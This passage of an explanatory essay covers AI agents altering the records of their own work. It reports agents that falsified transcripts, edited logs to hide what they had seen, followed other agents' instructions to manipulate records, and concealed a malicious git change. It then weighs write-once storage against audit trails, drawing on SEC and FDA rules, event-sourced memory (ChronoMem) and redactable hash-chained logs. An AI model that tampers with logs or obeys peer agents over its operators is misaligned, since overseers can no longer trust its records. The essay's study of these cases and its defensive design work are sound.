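Some agents were also doing what other agents told them to do. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, more than 15% of them about manipulating transcripts. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the models had been trained to collaborate in certain settings and might have treated such messages as instructions, which may explain how the work spread so quickly. The work still wasn't innocent, since the original task allowed only the intended flaw and agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of scope.

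Another reason for deletion is tidying up, which accounts for much of it in ordinary coding. Even the Hugging Face incident includes a near example. One agent set up an experiment to learn about the scorer, then removed it minutes before submitting its work. The deletion alone would have looked like an attempt to cover its tracks. According to its reasoning, the agent removed the experiment because the experiment was too likely to make it fail its own task. But tidying up can't explain the agents that edited logs with the stated aim of hiding what they had seen.

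The evidence for concealment from people is weaker. The investigators' scans found only rare and weak cases, such as the harmless description on the malicious change. Agents thought about automated security checks far more often, usually because a check was blocking their next step. No agent told a human what was happening, and only three to six considered it, but failing to report something is different from hiding it. The Mythos Preview case is stronger evidence, because people are the usual readers of a project's git history.

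These explanations matter to developers because they call for different remedies. If agents tamper to get a better score, removing impossible tasks and telling agents accurately how their work will be judged should help. Neither would do much about an agent that wanted to hide what it had done from people. The motive matters less to a person who reads the record afterwards, because a false entry written to fool a program will fool an auditor just as well.

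### How well agents hide things, and how often they try

The evidence so far suggests that agents aren't good at altering the record of their work undetected. The false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts were easy to spot, and agents wrote down their plans in detail. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that very successful tampering might leave no trace. But they argue that such tampering is far more sophisticated than the crude tests they saw, and that if agents had progressed from one to the other, some transcripts should show attempts of intermediate quality. They found none.

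This argument is sensible, but it assumes their scans can recognise a middling attempt. The scan for false entries missed several real cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The agents also improved quickly, as the first method to spread widely appeared on 9 July and they had considerably better ones by 11 July. Operators shouldn't design their logging around the poor concealment seen in July 2026, because that finding covers only those models over those few days.

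Nobody knows how often agents alter records in ordinary work. The 7% figure doesn't measure this, because the investigators found most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, where the methods were available. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 96 transcripts with clear evidence of false entries would be about 0.5% of the total, but nobody has reported checking the rest. Anthropic's figure has a better denominator, but it includes only what Anthropic detected and combines several kinds of cover-up with the git case.

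Published tests of cheating measure how often agents cheat, not whether they alter the record of their work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the rate of cheating on ordinary tasks for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, cheated in 8.0% of runs. An agent can cheat and still leave an accurate record of it, which is much better for oversight than a falsified log.

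METR has asked for the kind of access that would help. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data to see how often similar incidents happened during training. That would still leave out ordinary use. To measure the rate there, a developer could take a random sample of runs in which the agent had the rights to change its record, and compare each record with one that the agent couldn't reach. The sample would have to be large. If agents alter a share p of records, and the comparison catches every case, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is about

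n = 3 / p

For a rate of one in 100,000, that means 300,000 runs. Few operators have that many, but the largest AI companies do. The second record is harder to get because a developer has to set it up before the runs.

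## Should agents be stopped from rewriting, or only have old versions kept?

Some agents alter records, but operators have to set permissions without good figures on how often this happens. One option is to make important artifacts append-only or write-once, so that an agent can't change what is already there. The other is to let the agent revise freely while a separate program keeps every earlier version somewhere the agent can't write.

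In the sales run, the first option would have blocked the deletion at 10:02, and the other department's query at 10:05 would have returned the right answer. The second option would have preserved the 40 rows, but the query would still have returned a wrong answer, because an old version doesn't help someone who reads the new one in the meantime. Write-once storage is also simple to check, because any change is a fault and nobody has to judge whether the change was reasonable.

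But if the 40 rows really had been duplicates, a ban on rewriting would have stopped the agent from removing them, and later totals would have been wrong too. Agents revise so much of their work for good reasons that a general ban would probably block far more corrections than cover-ups. A ban can also fail even when no one misbehaves. An agent that can't edit its plan may write a second plan and follow that one, so the operator preserves a plan that is no longer in use. Something similar happened to American stockbrokers.

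### Stockbrokers and write-once storage

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 used to require broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep electronic records only on write-once storage, where nobody can overwrite or erase them. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) also allows an ordinary, editable system if it can recreate the original of any record that someone changes or deletes.

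The main reason was that firms couldn't run their business on write-once storage, because their working systems change with every transaction. They copied records into a second system only to satisfy the rule. The investment company Fidelity told the SEC that these copies were hard to search and that examiners usually asked for data from the working systems instead. The SEC agreed that its staff rarely requested the write-once copies, except when they suspected someone had altered a record.

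That exception is a fair argument for write-once storage, since an examiner most needs a protected copy when alteration is suspected. The SEC answered that a complete audit trail gives the same level of protection. This is true only if nobody can edit the trail, which depends on software and the people who administer it. But much write-once storage depends on them too, because since 2019 the SEC has accepted systems in which software alone prevents overwriting. The SEC also kept write-once storage as an option, so a firm can use it for emails, for example, and keep an audit trail for everything else.

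Several industry groups wanted a looser rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a result it could test. Under the audit-trail rule, an examiner can pick a changed record, ask for the original and see whether the firm produces it. An operator could test its agents' storage in the same way, by trying to recover the earlier versions of a few files that an agent has overwritten.

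The trail must include every change and deletion, when it was made, and who made it, if a person did. One commenter had pointed out that changes are often made by an automated process, so the SEC worded the final rule to cover automated actions too.

The trail doesn't have to include drafts. For example, a broker-dealer must keep a daily list of its trades, but its system may update the underlying information all day without a trail, because the rules require only the list. The SEC removed a phrase about "interim iterations" from its proposal to make this clear.

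### Drug companies and earlier entries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose an audit trail when it first wrote its rules for electronic records in 1997. The current rule, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trail, and changes to records "shall not obscure previously recorded information". Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself.

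Some companies asked for the rule to cover only changes meant as updates. The FDA refused because some changes may be "falsifications disguised as updates". An inspector can't know in advance which changes those are, so the audit trail has to cover every change. This reasoning applies well to agents, because a diff can look the same whether an agent was tidying its work or hiding something.

The FDA also insisted that the person who enters the data must not write or change the audit trail, since that would defeat its purpose. In a company that uses agents, the agent would often be the one entering the data. The FDA did allow the trail to come from elsewhere in the same company, a risk it can accept because it has the power to inspect.

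Recording begins when someone saves an entry. If a worker mistypes a lot number, the audit trail can omit the mistake if the worker corrects it before pressing the return key, but must include both versions if the correction comes after saving. The trail must also include important actions that aren't data entry, such as turning off an alarm.

| | SEC, after the 2022 amendment | FDA |
|---|---|---|
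| What the firm must be able to show | The original of any final record that someone changed or deleted | Every earlier saved entry |
| Drafts | Exempt unless another rule requires them | Exempt until someone saves them |
| Automated actions | Included | Not included in 1997, when the FDA was mainly concerned with human actions |
| How long the trail lasts | As long as the firm must keep the record | At least as long as the record |
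| Write-once storage | An alternative to the trail | Not mentioned in the clause |

The two rules could treat the sales run differently. If the table were only working data for a required daily report, the SEC's rule wouldn't require a trail of the seven minutes when the rows were missing. The FDA's rule would require one if the table were itself a record that the FDA requires and a person had saved the deletion. It is unclear whether an agent counts as a person entering data or as a device, because the FDA wrote the rule long before such agents existed.

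In response to complaints about cost, FDA said in *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) that it didn't intend to enforce this audit-trail requirement while it reconsidered the rules. Other regulations that forbid obscuring earlier entries still applied. The agency recommended basing decisions about audit trails on risk, and said they were particularly appropriate where people routinely change or delete regulated records. Buta, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, calls the clause one of the most under-implemented requirements for the industry's computer systems. Many companies log who changed what and when, and assume that this is enough.

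### Deriving the current version from a log

Under both rules, a firm keeps the current record with a trail of changes beside it. The two can disagree, for example if the program that writes the trail fails for an hour. Software developers often avoid this by storing only the changes. A program adds each change to an append-only log as an event, and computes the current state by applying the events in order:

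Sₙ = apply(eₙ, Sₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the latest event and Sₙ₋₁ is the state before it. This technique, called event sourcing, removes much of the conflict between the two options. An agent can revise its plan any number of times, because each revision is recorded as a new event. The agent can work from the current plan without reading the old ones, and a reviewer can compute the plan as it stood at any earlier time. If agents can change the plan only through the log, a change missing from the log never takes effect.

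Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, apply the idea to agents' memory. Their system works with Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for building agents. Whenever the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem does the following:

1. It adds the change to an append-only log, with a sequence number and the time.
2. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory as a new version.
3. It stores a short description of what changed, which makes the version easier to find.
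4. It moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version.

These steps form a single database transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does. The agent reads only the version that HEAD points to.

Suppose the sales agent keeps notes on how to prepare its reports:

| Date | Event | Notes the agent then works from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Add "Report totals in euros" | Euros |
| 2 March | Add "Exclude refunds" | Euros, exclude refunds |
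| 9 March | Replace "Exclude refunds" with "Include refunds" | Euros, include refunds |
| 12 March | Restore the version of 2 March | Euros, exclude refunds |

If the agent had kept these notes in an ordinary file, nobody reading the file after 12 March could tell that it had ever included refunds. With the log and the snapshots, a reviewer puzzled by a total from 10 March can look up the notes from that day.

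The snapshots let ChronoMem restore a version quickly, without replaying the log, but they take up space. If an agent writes 1,000 notes of one kilobyte each, the log takes up about one megabyte, but saving a full copy of the growing memory after each note takes up about 500 megabytes. Copy-on-write storage would avoid most of the extra storage.

### How well ChronoMem restores memory

A user can restore a version by giving its number or by describing it in ordinary words, for example as the state before a conversation about a trip to Paris. When given a description, ChronoMem searches its notes on each version by keyword and by meaning, merges the two lists of results, and has another model rerank the best candidates.

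Su and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. After reading a whole conversation, the agent received a request to undo part of it. The request gave no version numbers or dates, and the agent had to answer questions as if the later part had never happened.

ChronoMem chose exactly the right version for only 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo. On MemoryAgentBench the figure was 33.4% according to the paper's results table and 39.4% according to its text. The answers were still better than with the other methods. These are averages over the three language models that Su and colleagues tested:

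| Method | LoCoMo, answer score | MemoryAgentBench, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to act as if the later part hadn't happened | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| The same, with the whole conversation in view | 17.8% | 20.3% |
| Search the memory for relevant passages | 25.1% | 33.6% |
| ChronoMem | 35.3% | 51.2% |

The agent could often answer correctly from the wrong version, presumably because neighbouring versions share most of their content. The very low scores in the first row may be partly due to the models' small size (seven or eight billion parameters). Today's best models would probably follow the instruction better, but hiding the later notes is still a more dependable way to make an agent disregard them than asking it to.

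The bigger concern for oversight is that ChronoMem deletes every version after the one it restores, because it keeps a single line of history. If it picks a version that is too early, it also deletes the one the user wanted. It picked the wrong version for about four in five LoCoMo requests, so an operator should show users the chosen version before restoring it and keep the later ones.

Su and colleagues mention other limits. They didn't test the system with many simultaneous users, and they built the undo requests from the benchmarks' annotations, so real requests may be vaguer. ChronoMem restores only memory, so it can't retract a report that the agent has already sent. If the agent searches its memory through a separate index, ChronoMem updates that index only after the restore, and the update isn't guaranteed to succeed, so a search could still return notes written after the restored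 version.

### Why a restore needs its own entry

Su and colleagues' published restore procedure loads the old snapshot, moves HEAD and deletes the later versions. It doesn't add an event to the log. That is fine for a user who only wants to undo a mistake, but it makes the log misleading as a record.

In the example, the log would contain the first three events and nothing for 12 March. A reviewer who replayed it would conclude that the agent's notes still contained the instruction to include refunds. If the total from 13 March excluded refunds, the agent would then appear to have ignored its instructions, when it had followed them exactly.

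The error also carries over into later states. Let S₂ be the notes of 2 March and S₃ those of 9 March. If the agent adds another note, e₄, after the unlogged restore, then

actual notes = apply(e₄, S₂)

replayed notes = apply(e₄, S₃)

The two may never agree again. The solution is to log the restore as its own event, e₄, and define its result as S₂. The next note becomes e₅, replaying the log gives the right result, and version 3 stays available. Git offers a similar choice. "git revert" undoes an earlier commit by adding a new one, while "git reset" moves the branch back. Su and colleagues compare their own method to a reset.

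The entry should also include who asked for the restore and why. This matters more for a restore than for an ordinary edit because one restore can reverse weeks of changes, including people's corrections. If an agent's memory contains permissions, restoring an old version could bring back a permission that somebody has since withdrawn. Permissions are therefore safer stored outside any memory that an agent can restore.

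### Erasing content without breaking the log

A restore can also bring back information that the operator had a duty to delete. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase their address, which an agent once saved as a note in its memory. The address is still in one log event, in every snapshot taken while the note existed, and in any copy that a second writer keeps. The company may be legally required to delete the event, but deleting it from a hash-chained log breaks the chain.

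Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, offers a way out. aiAuthZ is a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy and logs each decision. It runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each row in its log contains the encrypted content, a hash of that content, and the details of the decision. The row's own hash is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ fᵢ)

where i is the row's number and fᵢ contains the decision and the hash of the content. The encrypted content itself isn't part of the formula, so the gateway can clear it and the chain will still verify. The gateway then marks the row as redacted and adds a new row to record the redaction. It does this for rows that are past their retention period, and the same method can satisfy a request for erasure.

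A reviewer loses a lot when content is erased. If the operator used such a log for the agent's notes and erased the content of the 9 March event, the reviewer could still see that the agent made a change that day and that the policy allowed it, but not whether the change concerned refunds or a customer's address. If someone else has kept a copy, the reviewer can hash it to check that it is genuine, but the company was supposed to delete such copies.

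Erasure also interferes with replay, because a program can't apply an event whose content is gone or recompute the states that depend on it. Before clearing an event, the operator should save a snapshot of the current state without the erased information, so that replay can start from there.

The remaining hash can also reveal deleted content that was short and predictable, such as a phone number, because someone could hash likely numbers until one matched. An operator can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, and destroying that value along with the content. Without the value, nobody can authenticate a surviving copy, but destroying it is probably still the right choice for personal data.

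Someone with something to hide could misuse erasure. Logging each redaction helps, because a reviewer can then ask for the request or retention rule behind it. The agent should not be allowed to erase anything. Kodathala's evidence that the erasure method works comes from software tests. The design also relies on trusting whoever runs the gateway, so the log still needs an outside anchor.

### What the rules for AI require

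No current AI rule settles whether agents may rewrite their work. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, an amendment of July 2026 set the dates from which this applies:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

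Whether the article covers an agent depends on what the agent is for. It may cover a model that sorts job applications but not the same model used as a coding assistant. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them. A company could record events automatically and still let its agent overwrite every plan without keeping the old version.

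Two technical standards should fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). The European standard prEN 18229-1 covers the same subject. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical content and the European one links it to the AI Act, so that a company following the European standard can be presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

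Neither standard was final in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had been at stage 50.20, part of final-draft approval, since 28 August. The European standard was listed as "under approval" on 29 September. Details can change before publication, so companies that want to rely on these standards should check the published versions.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is more specific about protecting logs. AI Identity Management System (AIMS) covers how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. Its first working-group version, from September 2026, states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". This requirement binds only software that claims to follow the draft, which isn't law and which the IETF may still change.

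AIMS would protect the log better than it protects old versions. Zhao notes that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log with only those fields could record that an agent updated a note on 9 March, but not the note's text before or after the update. The entry would be secure, but an operator who wanted to restore the old note would need to have stored a copy of it as well.

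### A rule for each kind of artifact

Operators don't have to choose one rule for everything. How strict to be depends mainly on how often an agent has good reason to revise an artifact, and on how much harm a wrong version could do before anyone noticed. The following arrangement is a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

| Artifact | Who may write | What to keep | For how long |
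|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch notes | The agent, freely | The final version, if anyone needs it | Until someone accepts the work |
| Code | The agent on its own branch; changes to the main branch need a reviewer's approval | All commits, including those the agent replaced | Main branch: the life of the project. Replaced commits: until the period for complaints ends |
| Plans | The agent, by adding new versions | Every version and the time of each change | As long as the log of the run |
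| Memory | The agent and its users, through an event log | Every change and restore, apart from content the operator must erase | As long as someone could dispute a decision based on it |
| Approvals | The person who approves, through a system the agent can't write to | A write-once entry with the exact action approved; any withdrawal as a new entry | As long as someone could dispute the action |
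| Logs | The harness and a second writer, never the agent | An append-only, anchored record, with a new entry for each correction or erasure | At least as long as the artifacts they explain |

The first row follows the SEC's exemption for drafts. It works only if the notes are temporary. Once a later session or another agent relies on a note, the operator should treat it as memory, whatever folder it is in.

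Approvals are the clearest case for write-once storage. People rarely have a good reason to edit an old approval, and an agent that could change one could make an unauthorised action look authorised. Write-once storage suits plans and memory poorly, because agents have to revise them constantly for them to be useful. Code falls in between, and programmers already handle it sensibly by letting people and agents experiment on branches while protecting the main one.

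Keeping old versions is not enough to protect live business data. In the sales run, the operator could have required approval for deletions or, more simply, given the agent its own copy of the table. The agent could then have removed the 40 rows, computed its summary and discovered its mistake without affecting anyone else's queries.
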